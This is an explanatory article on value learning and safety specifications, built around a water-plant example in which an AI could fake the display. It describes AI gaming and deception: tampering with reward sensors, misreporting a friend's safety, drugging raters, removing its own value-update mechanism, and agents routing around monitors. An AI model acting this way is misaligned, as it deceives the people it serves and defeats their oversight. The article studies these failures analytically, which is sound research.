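# Learning from human judgement which world states an AI should aim for, and defining shutdown without it

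## What does it mean to give an AI a goal about states of the world?

Value learning is the proposal that an artificial intelligence (AI) should work out what to aim for from evidence about what people value, such as their ratings, choices and corrections, instead of having designers write out the goal. In one version, people judge descriptions of possible states of the world, the AI learns to predict their judgements, and it then acts to bring about a state that they would accept. Researchers in a related area study whether an AI can have at least one goal, shutting down, that engineers can define without anyone judging the resulting state of the world. Both areas use a few concepts from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

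### States, histories and utility

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of the field: people define an objective, and the machine finds actions that are expected to achieve it. Route planners and chess programs both fit this description.

An objective about the world at large refers to world states. A world state (w) is a full description of how things are at one time, including what no one observes. For example, if a town's water main contains bacteria that no instrument has detected, w still includes them. Nobody could write out such a description, so theorists work with small substitutes, such as the settings of two railway switches or the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box.

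A world history is a sequence of states. The difference between a state and a history matters when people care about how things came about as well as how they ended up. Suppose one town's water was clean all year and another's was contaminated for a week in March. The two towns may look much alike in December, and a goal that refers only to December counts the contamination only through the traces it left. Russell accordingly describes human objectives as preferences over "complete futures".

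A utility function assigns a number to each state or history, and an agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average, because its actions have uncertain results. Suppose that one plan leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth −10 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A second plan is certain to lead to a state worth 6. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the first plan, despite the one-in-ten chance of the bad state.

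Russell traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when Antoine Arnauld proposed acting to maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced external quantities such as money with an internal one, utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. The conditions don't limit what the utility function favours, so an agent can meet all of them while pursuing something terrible.

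### A goal about the world and a reward signal

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much as possible over time. This is different from having a goal about the world, even if people send a high reward whenever the world goes well.

An AI that seeks high reward may act differently from one that seeks a particular state of the world once it can affect the channel through which its reward arrives. Take an AI that runs a water plant and receives its reward from a purity sensor. It can raise the reward by cleaning the water or by feeding the sensor a false signal. If all that counts is the number received, the second method is as good as the first and may well take less effort. Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,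 argues that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control over its reward channel. He concludes that its designers have to specify its goals in terms of outcomes.

An AI with a goal about outcomes instead uses a model of the world to predict the state that each available action would lead to, then applies its utility function to that predicted state. When it evaluates tampering with the sensor, it predicts dirty water and a false reading. If its utility function gives dirty water a low number, tampering gets a low score, however good the reading would look.

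Researchers also use the word "reward" for a function that designers define over states, which causes some confusion. The blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* treats utility functions and reward functions as interchangeable for its purposes, provided that both can depend on history. Soares's objection applies to rewards that designers define in terms of what the system observes. A goal about outcomes avoids that problem, but someone still has to supply the right utility function.

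### Why people cannot write the goal out by hand

Soares asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer. Its designers have carefully specified the goal as finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. This goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects. The designers presumably wanted a cure without any of those things, but they did not include that in the goal.

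Soares grants that a system clever enough to cure cancer might know what its designers meant, but argues that this knowledge would not make it adopt their purpose. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. The designers must therefore build the system to pursue their intentions as well as understand them.

The omissions matter partly because an AI often will not leave alone what its goal does not cover. Russell (2014) explains in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care a great deal about one of those variables.

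This happens because the variables compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises the argument with a model in which the world has L attributes, people want more of every one, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The designers give the AI an objective that refers to fewer than L attributes. If the AI settled on a state in which an omitted attribute was above its minimum, it could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the first state could not have been optimal. Every omitted attribute is therefore at its minimum in any state where the optimisation comes to rest.

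Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two as far as it can. If those can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that overall utility rose for a while under such an objective, levelled off and then fell, and that every choice of two attributes eventually left people worse off than at the start. A designer who checks the results too soon will therefore see an improvement.

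The theorem about minimums does not by itself establish a disaster, since an attribute's lowest level may be tolerable. To show that losses can be unlimited, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and gains in other attributes must be unable to make up for its fall indefinitely. The outcome may also depend on how strongly the system optimises. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that Russell's claim is likely to hold when maximising a variable takes it to unusual values, but adds that it might not hold when a variable need only reach some plausible value.

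Designers who tried to list everything that matters would miss things, and a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* suggests why. Someone wishes for their elderly mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion that throws her out would satisfy the wish. A human helper would never think of blowing up the building. People discard terrible plans before they become aware of them, so they do not think to forbid them.

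Adding prohibitions one at a time does not solve this. Soares discusses Bill Hibbard's early proposal to have an AI maximise positive human emotions, as detected by a trained recogniser. The highest score would come from a vast number of cheap animatronic figures with happy faces. If the designers require real humans, the system might drug them. If they forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Each rule blocks one method, and the system switches to the nearest one still allowed because it is still maximising the same quantity. The problem does not depend on superintelligence. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On the real hardware, the algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers' abstract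 description of the board had not included that possibility.

Even a complete list of the attributes people care about would not be enough, because an AI could weigh them differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such an AI. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and has reliable data on the number of meals it serves and on customer satisfaction. Its utility function increases with both, but can still be highest when the AI gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

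In another example from the same paper, an AI sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible states. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the state in which two trains crash, 0. The AI's values agree exactly on the first three, but it gives the crash 1.0. With enough power to optimise, it will bring about the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make such an outcome possible. With twenty switches there are more than a million states, and an error in the value of any one of them might lead to disaster. They prove that these bad utility functions exist and can pass a strict test of similarity to human values, but say explicitly that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

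Some people would still prefer a rough goal they can state to a precise one they cannot. In an online discussion of Soares's report, also titled *The Value Learning Problem*, one participant proposed life expectancy, arguing that it is easier to measure than happiness and is a good guide to which societies are good to be born into. Another answered with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. Long life goes with other good things at present, but an AI that optimised it directly could find many ways to make life longer and worse. The first participant conceded that simple measures would probably fail as the goal of a powerful AI and defended them as a way to compare societies, which is a much weaker claim.

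These objections apply to hand-written goals for a powerful system that acts in the open world, but not to those for chess or circuit verification, where the rules contain everything that matters. They are the main reason for turning to value learning.

### True value, judgement and the learned judge

If an AI is to learn its goal from people, three quantities need separate names.

- True value, V(w), is how good a state is by the standards people would hold with full information and reflection.
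- Judgement, J(w), is the rating a human judge gives a state after inspecting the visible part of it.
- The learned judge, M(w), is the AI's own model of the human judgement, which it uses to rate states no one has rated.

Soares gives an example in which V and J differ. A man asks an AI system to help a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety. It can also abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the saved resources on improving the man's life, and report that the friend is safe. The man believes the report and rates the second option higher, because it seems to give him everything the first would have and more. He would be appalled if he knew the facts, since his standards haven't changed and only his information is wrong.

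M adds a different source of error. An AI that compares thousands of plans cannot ask a person about each one, so it generalises from the ratings it has, and may do so wrongly. More ratings or better learning methods can bring M closer to J, but they don't bring J closer to V. If the person giving the ratings is misinformed, an M that matches J perfectly will reproduce the resulting errors.

V may not be a single definite thing. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author acknowledges that people's choices contradict one another, but suggests that one could in principle still rank all possible courses of action and derive a utility function from the ranking. Another participant replies that the ranking would itself consist of difficult judgement calls, with no clear standard for what counts as a mistake. This dispute matters less when nearly everyone would agree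 once they knew the facts, as with contaminated drinking water.

### The water plant

A town puts an AI in charge of its water plant. The AI controls the pumps, the filters, the chemical dosing and the display in the room where human judges sit. The judges see only the display and do not test the water. The plant can end up in one of four states, and a state is acceptable if it scores 5 or more.

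| State | Water | Display | True value V | Judgement J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | Accurate | 10 | 8 |
| B | Mediocre but safe | Accurate | 6 | 6 |
| C | Contaminated | Accurate | −10 | −10 |
| D | Contaminated | Perfect figures | −10 | 9 |

When the display is accurate, the judges put A, B and C in the right order and on the right side of the threshold. Their 8 for A is a little low, as one would expect if the accurate figures for a working plant include small, harmless blemishes. The water in D is as bad as in C, so the difference in their ratings comes entirely from the display. Invented figures don't need to include any blemishes, so the judges rate D higher than A.

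An AI in this plant might aim to reach the best-rated state, which is A by true value and D by judgement. Or it might aim to reach any state in the acceptable set, meaning the states rated at or above the threshold. That set contains A and B by true value, and A, B and D by judgement.

The second aim is less demanding. An AI with that aim has no reason to look further once it reaches B, whereas an AI with the first aim has a reason to keep looking as long as some other state might score higher. The post *Edge instantiation* argues that the highest-scoring solution systematically tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possibilities, far from the ordinary cases people had in mind. Several researchers are therefore interested in systems that stop short of the maximum. Soares calls limited optimisation a promising avenue, and Cross and colleagues recommend work on quantilizers, which choose from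 a top fraction of the available actions instead of taking the single best.

If the AI in the water plant settles for an acceptable state, the ratings no longer single out D, but they still permit it. Whether the AI ends up in D depends on how it chooses among the states that pass. No threshold on the ratings can admit A and exclude D, because D is rated higher than A.

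## How could value learning say which states are acceptable?

The AI at the water plant needs a rating for every state it might bring about, but people will rate only a few of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend those judgements to the rest. Some would tell an AI which states are acceptable, but others would only rank the states, so the AI could tell that one is better than another but not whether either is good enough.

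### Weighing many candidate goals

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving an AI a pool of possible utility functions instead of one. Each function is a hypothesis about what people want, and the designers supply a rule for what counts as evidence about them. The AI uses the rule to assign each function a probability, then chooses actions that do well on average across the pool.

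Let h be the history of everything the AI has done and observed so far, and let h′ be a complete history that might follow if it takes action a. The AI chooses the action for which this sum is highest:

Σ over h′ of P(h′ | h, a) × [Σ over U of P(U | h′) × U(h′)]

The part in square brackets is the average rating that the candidate functions give one possible future, with each function weighted by the probability it would have after all the evidence in that future. The outer sum averages over futures. *Value learning*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares the design to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable models of its environment.

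Suppose the pool for the water plant contains two functions. The water function rates states by their true value V, and the display function rates them as the judges do, by J. If the water function has probability p, state A is worth 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p on average, and state D is worth −10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 19p. The AI chooses A over D whenever p is greater than 1/21, or about 5%. It doesn't need to be confident that people care about the water itself, because D scores 20 points lower than A under the water function and only one point higher under the display function.

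If p is only 0.04, the AI favours D, by 8.24 to 8.08. Suppose the judges then discover that a figure on the display was wrong and order the AI to flush the pipes. If the designers' rule makes such an order nine times as likely under the water function, p rises to about 0.27. State A is then worth 8.5 and D 3.8.

The AI can also gain by asking before it acts. With p at 0.04, it expects 8.24 if it goes straight to D. If a truthful answer would settle which function is right, it expects 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 9 = 9.04 from asking first, since it can then choose A or D accordingly. Asking helps because the formula rates each future with the probabilities the AI would have by then. The post *Value learners and wireheading* makes the same point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which has to evaluate its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. The post argues that such an AI can't tamper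 with its goal the way a reward-seeking system tampers with its reward, because the designers' rule determines which observations may change the utility function.

If the rule for learning from answers treats an answer as equally good evidence whether the AI asked a fair question or a leading one, the AI may be able to use leading questions to steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that updates its values in this way as selecting the values it will come to have.

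The designers also have to put the candidate functions on a common scale. Multiplying every rating in the display function by 100 does not change the preferences it describes, but the AI would then choose A over D only if p were above 0.83. Evidence about which states people prefer does not show which scale is right.

Dewey's formula ranks actions but has no threshold for which states are acceptable. Designers could add a threshold to each candidate function and have the AI look for states that are probably acceptable. With the plant's threshold of 5, A and B pass under both functions, and D passes only under the display function. At p = 0.5, D therefore has a 50% chance of being acceptable, while A and B are certain to be.

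### Learning from labelled outcomes

Inductive value learning, as Soares describes it, resembles ordinary machine learning. Programmers can't write down a rule for recognising cats in a video, but they can train a system on labelled examples. Similarly, people might label outcomes as good or bad and have an AI generalise from the labels.

The AI in this proposal builds a causal model of the world from large amounts of data and chooses actions by rating the outcomes the model predicts. Some of its observations contain labels from people, and the AI uses each label to adjust its ratings of the outcomes it thinks the label applies to.

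Unlike an image classifier, which receives a picture, this system has to classify a possible future inside its own world model, so it must connect each label to something in that model. If an operator labels Tuesday's conditions at the plant acceptable, the label might refer to the water in the main or to the figures on the display. The two agree in states A, B and C, so labels on those states fit both interpretations. Whether any amount of evidence could settle such questions is a separate problem.

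The connection can also break later. Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the system's world model. The system then develops a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome under the new theory gets the same rating. The system's behavior now depends on the tiny probability it still gives to the old theory.

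Researchers call this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of basic kinds of thing a model uses to describe the world. The water plant could have this problem too. An early model might have a single variable for water quality, and a later one might replace it with the concentrations of a thousand substances and microbes. The AI could not tell from the old labels which of these matter. Soares suggests that the AI could reinterpret its training data whenever it improves its model, but he thinks formalising this idea would require new insights.

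Inductive value learning can produce a set of acceptable outcomes directly. If people label each outcome "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the AI learns a boundary between the two. It then has no grounds for choosing between two outcomes with the same label. If the labels are numerical, the AI can rank the outcomes, but someone has to decide which number is high enough to count as acceptable.

An AI with a good model of people may already have the information to answer many of the questions it would otherwise ask them. Soares therefore sketches another design in which programmers mark part of the world model as "the operator" and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part.

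### Asking modelled people about the future

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard worked out a design of this kind in detail in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He starts from evidence that people cannot accurately write down their own values. In one experiment, men chose which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compares specifying human values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed experts' rules.

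Learning values statistically requires a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is dangerous before it has learned them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard tries to avoid this problem by using two agents. The first only observes. Many separate, less capable systems talk to one person each, and the first agent uses the record to build a model of the world that includes a model of every person. Hibbard proves that this agent will report its model accurately. The agent's score depends only on the model and on a record completed before it began computing, so it can't improve its score by changing what it reports.

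The second agent acts in the world. To evaluate a possible future, it has the modelled version of each person rate that future from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic and may produce different ratings, so the agent weights each rating by its probability and then averages over all the people.

The simplest version would ask modelled future people how much they like their lives. Hibbard points out that the AI could get high ratings by altering the people. At the water plant, it might bring about state C and add a drug to the water that makes the residents content with anything, so they would rate their lives a 1.

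Hibbard prevents this by separating the time at which people give their ratings from the time that they rate. His utility function has three arguments, which can be written u(h_m, h_x, h′):

- h_m is the history from which the AI learned its model of the world.
- h_x is the history up to the moment at which the raters live.
- h′ is the history that leads up to the future they are rating.

The AI sets h_x equal to h_m, so the raters are people as they are now. It runs two copies of its world model, one at the present and one at the end of the imagined future. A modelled resident in the present explores the future through simulated sights and sounds, then gives it a number. Today's residents would be horrified by the drugged town and rate it near 0. The AI cannot raise that number by changing what the residents will want later, because the calculation doesn't use their later wants.

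The same reasoning applies to the list of people whose ratings count. Hibbard fixes the list at the start, because an AI that could add names would have a reason to create people who are easy to please. If the model predicts that someone will be dead at the time of rating, that person stays on the list with a rating of 0. Dropping the dead could give the AI a reason to cause the deaths of people who rate its results poorly.

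Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving our old values after we had changed. He therefore has the second agent relearn people's values periodically, and he updates the list of people as well. The relearning is part of the agent's definition, so the agent does not decide whether it happens. But he acknowledges that an AI maximising its present utility function might calculate that a later update would interfere with that goal, and act to remove the updating mechanism.

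People may use the numbers from 0 to 1 differently, and no rigorous method exists for adding up different people's ratings. Hibbard treats the limits of the scale as something like one person, one vote. He also wants the AI to give priority to those who are worst off, so he passes each rating through a function f that rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones. For example, a future that everyone rates 0.5 has the same average rating as one that half the people rate 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If f(x) = log₂(1 + x), averaging the transformed ratings gives 0.58 for the equal future and 0.53 for the unequal one. Hibbard rejects the more extreme option of counting only the least satisfied person, partly because one inconsolable person could then leave the AI with no way to improve its score.

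Hibbard's design ranks futures. An average rating of 0.6 does not show that a future is acceptable, because nobody told the raters what 0.6 means. A small change would let the design identify a set of acceptable futures. The AI could ask each modelled person whether they would accept a future, yes or no, and count it as acceptable if, say, 90% would. People would still have to choose the percentage.

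Hibbard argues that the agent would never cause human extinction as a side effect, since nearly everyone would give extinction the lowest possible rating. This follows if the agent models people well and predicts outcomes accurately, as he assumes. He offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He also grants that visualising a future is less accurate than living in it, and that no computer in this universe could solve his equations exactly.

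### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a number. The standard way of turning such choices into ratings is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If states A and B have ratings r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

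The judges at the water plant rate A at 8 and B at 6. The gap is 2, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. For D against A, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

The AI looks for the ratings that make people's choices most likely. If people prefer A to B in 88 out of 100 comparisons, it infers that A's rating is higher by ln(88/12), or about 2. It can train a model in the same way to predict ratings for states that no one has compared.

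The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This table gives an example for the four states of the plant.

| State | Judges' ratings | Ratings minus 4 | Ratings plus 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| B (mediocre but safe) | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| C (contaminated, accurate display) | −10 | −14 | 5 |
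| D (contaminated, perfect figures) | 9 | 5 | 24 |

All three columns predict the same choices, so no number of further comparisons among these states would favour one column over another. But with a threshold of 5, the judges' own ratings admit A, B and D, the ratings minus 4 admit only D, and the ratings plus 15 admit everything, including water that the display shows to be contaminated. Comparisons determine the ratings only up to an added constant, so they can't determine which states are acceptable.

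To fix the constant, someone has to make at least one judgement that isn't a comparison among the states. The judges might say that B deserves a 6, or describe a state they regard as only just acceptable and then compare the others with it.

Comparisons also show little about how bad a terrible state is. With the gap of 16 between B and C, the formula predicts that a judge would prefer C about once in nine million comparisons. With a gap of 8, the rate would be about once in 3,000. A hundred judges would almost certainly all choose B in either case, so their choices would not distinguish a bad state from a far worse one.

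Developers already use comparisons on a large scale to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The missing constant doesn't matter here, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change which answer scores best.

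AI systems now supply many of the judgements. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to written principles. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), rates the original paper as having a high risk of bias, partly because it has thin evaluation, makes unquantified claims and uses AI judges with no independent standard of correctness. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

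Developers also combine rankings with pass-or-fail judgements. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it trained its R1 model using fixed rules to check answers to mathematics and programming problems. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on pairs of answers that another of its language models had compared. For safety, it trained a reward model on single answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", which gives a boundary between safe and unsafe answers as well as an order.

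These methods use ratings of answers or of records of what a system did. Rating an answer about the plant isn't the same as rating the state of the town, so a "safe" label on an answer doesn't define which world states are acceptable. Researchers have also studied assistance games, in which an AI treats people's actions and corrections as evidence of their goals, but mainly to work out whether such an AI would let people switch it off.

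### Judges under ideal conditions

If a judge has seen only the display, they will rate D at 9, and an AI that learns from them will learn the same mistake. Some researchers have therefore proposed defining the goal by the judgement people would reach under much better conditions. This aims directly at true value V. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines a world's utility as how good the article's author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity.

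*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to make such a definition mathematically precise. According to the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, people supply a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's utility function is whichever one the brain settles on.

The AI would have to estimate the result of this process, because nobody could run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Mathematicians can estimate that number with the prime number theorem, which gives roughly N / ln N primes below a large number N. An AI could perhaps be just as confident that a person would still object to contaminated drinking water after centuries of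 thought, but it has no comparable theorem for questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

Christiano claims only that, to his knowledge, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He does not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. An AI might become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. A person who has spent centuries in a simulated environment may also be very unlike anyone alive, so it is unclear why their conclusions should bind the rest of us. And if the simulated person tries to predict how the AI will behave, the AI could choose its behaviour to influence which utility function the person picks.

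In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. People would supply the rules for this extrapolation, and their actual minds would be its starting point. No one has shown how much different people's wishes would converge.

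Christiano's proposal produces a utility function, which ranks states but doesn't separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones unless the simulated person also names a threshold. Yudkowsky's proposal comes closer to defining an acceptable set. He wanted people's extrapolated wishes to have strong power to stop something they would regret, and he required much more agreement before the AI could act on a wish for a specific positive change. The AI would rule out a state if enough people would object to it on reflection, even if they couldn't agree on which remaining state was best.

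### Writing a safety specification

Designers can also define the set of acceptable states without an AI learning it from ratings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of failure under that model.

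For the water plant, engineers might require a less than one-in-a-million chance in any year that bacteria in the outgoing water exceed a legal limit. States A and B meet the limit, and C and D do not. The specification doesn't favour A over B, so the AI would need some other goal to choose between them.

The specification excludes D because it refers to bacteria in the water, but it would admit D if it mistakenly referred to the figures on the display instead. The verifier can't detect this mistake, since it checks only whether the system meets the specification. Nor can it detect an error in the world model. If the model leaves out a cracked pipe that lets sewage in after the filters, the proof is still valid, but it applies to the modelled plant and not the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification.

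A limit on bacteria is fairly easy to state, but a general rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for each and concede that neither is easy to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications that an AI has learned. The second option again raises the question of what people value, this time as part of the specification.

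Language models can help write specifications, but not reliably. On one benchmark covered by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Many others were grammatically valid but wrong, which is dangerous because such formulas can pass every later check. In another study, monitors blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of AI agents that carried out transactions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

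*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that such methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. In 2025 Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems for the purpose. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

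In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. These tools were originally meant for systems that control physical equipment, but their scope now also includes software, hardware and scientific models. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified safeguards, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme will begin with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Its possible later applications include water and wastewater operations.

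Ammann's example specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. Someone has to choose that limit, and the programme is funding research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

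## Is there enough evidence to fix what people value?

Every method of value learning relies on evidence such as choices, labels or comparisons, and this evidence may not be enough to determine what people value. People's behaviour fits many different sets of values, depending on which of their actions count as mistakes. Even if an AI knows how people describe what they value, it still has to find those things in its own model of the world.

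### Separating goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a person's goals, written as a reward function, from what the person does. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so. But people make systematic mistakes, so an AI has to infer both what a person wants and how they turn it into actions. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the process that turns goals into actions a planner. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner produces that person's policy from the reward function.

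Suppose an AI once watched a human operator run the water plant from the display room. The operator had to choose between the old control program, which would lead to state A, and a new one, which would contaminate the water but show perfect figures, as in state D. The operator compared the two displays and chose the new program. The AI could explain this choice in at least three ways.

| Explanation | How the operator chooses | Reward for A, B, C, D | Best state by that reward |
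|---|---|---|---|
| Wants good figures | Picks the highest reward | 8, 6, −10, 9 | D |
| Wants clean water but trusts the display | Picks what would have the highest reward if the display were accurate | 10, 6, −10, −10 | A |
| Wants bad figures but always chooses wrongly | Picks the lowest reward | −8, −6, 10, −9 | C |

The first explanation uses the judges' ratings J, the second uses the true values V, and the third uses J with every sign reversed. All three predict the same choice between every pair of states, including D over A. But an AI that adopted the operator's goal and pursued it competently would aim for a different state under each explanation.

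An experiment could help decide between the first two explanations. If someone told the operator that the new program's figures were invented, and the operator went back to the old program, that would favour the second explanation. The AI could still keep the first by adding a quirk, such as a habit of giving up good figures whenever someone criticises them. The second explanation also has a reversed version, in which the operator wants contaminated water and always picks whatever looks least likely to provide it. No experiment can rule this version out, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

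Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. Even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the person's actual behaviour. Watching a rational person in enough different environments resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but it does not necessarily resolve this one.

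Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Any compatible pair produces the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. They identify three pairs that come close to this minimum:

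- The planner ignores the reward and always produces the person's policy, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The person wants nothing on the first account, never makes a mistake on the second, and makes only mistakes on the third. None of these accounts would help an AI decide what to do for the person.

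A sensible account of someone's errors has to contain much more information, because it has to specify how large each human bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment on anchoring, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People's answers about their own values can also change with the order of the survey questions. An AI that adopts a particular account of someone's errors therefore adds information that the behaviour does not contain.

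This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with qualitative support, because proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable account. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. The result about mirror images does not depend on the conjecture. A planner and reward with their signs reversed are about as simple as the originals in any reasonable language, so an AI cannot use simplicity to determine whether people want clean water or contaminated water.

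An AI also can't avoid the problem by choosing an action that is fairly good under every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the difference between the best result an agent could have achieved and the one it did achieve. If each state of the plant could be worth anything from −10 to 10, the maximum regret is 20 points, and every way of choosing a state risks a regret of at least 10.

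### Assumptions about human error

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would let an AI infer the rest from data. Several research programmes supply such assumptions, each with a different drawback.

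The most common assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. Under it, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Because β cannot be negative, the model assumes that people never systematically pick the worse option, which rules out the mirror images.

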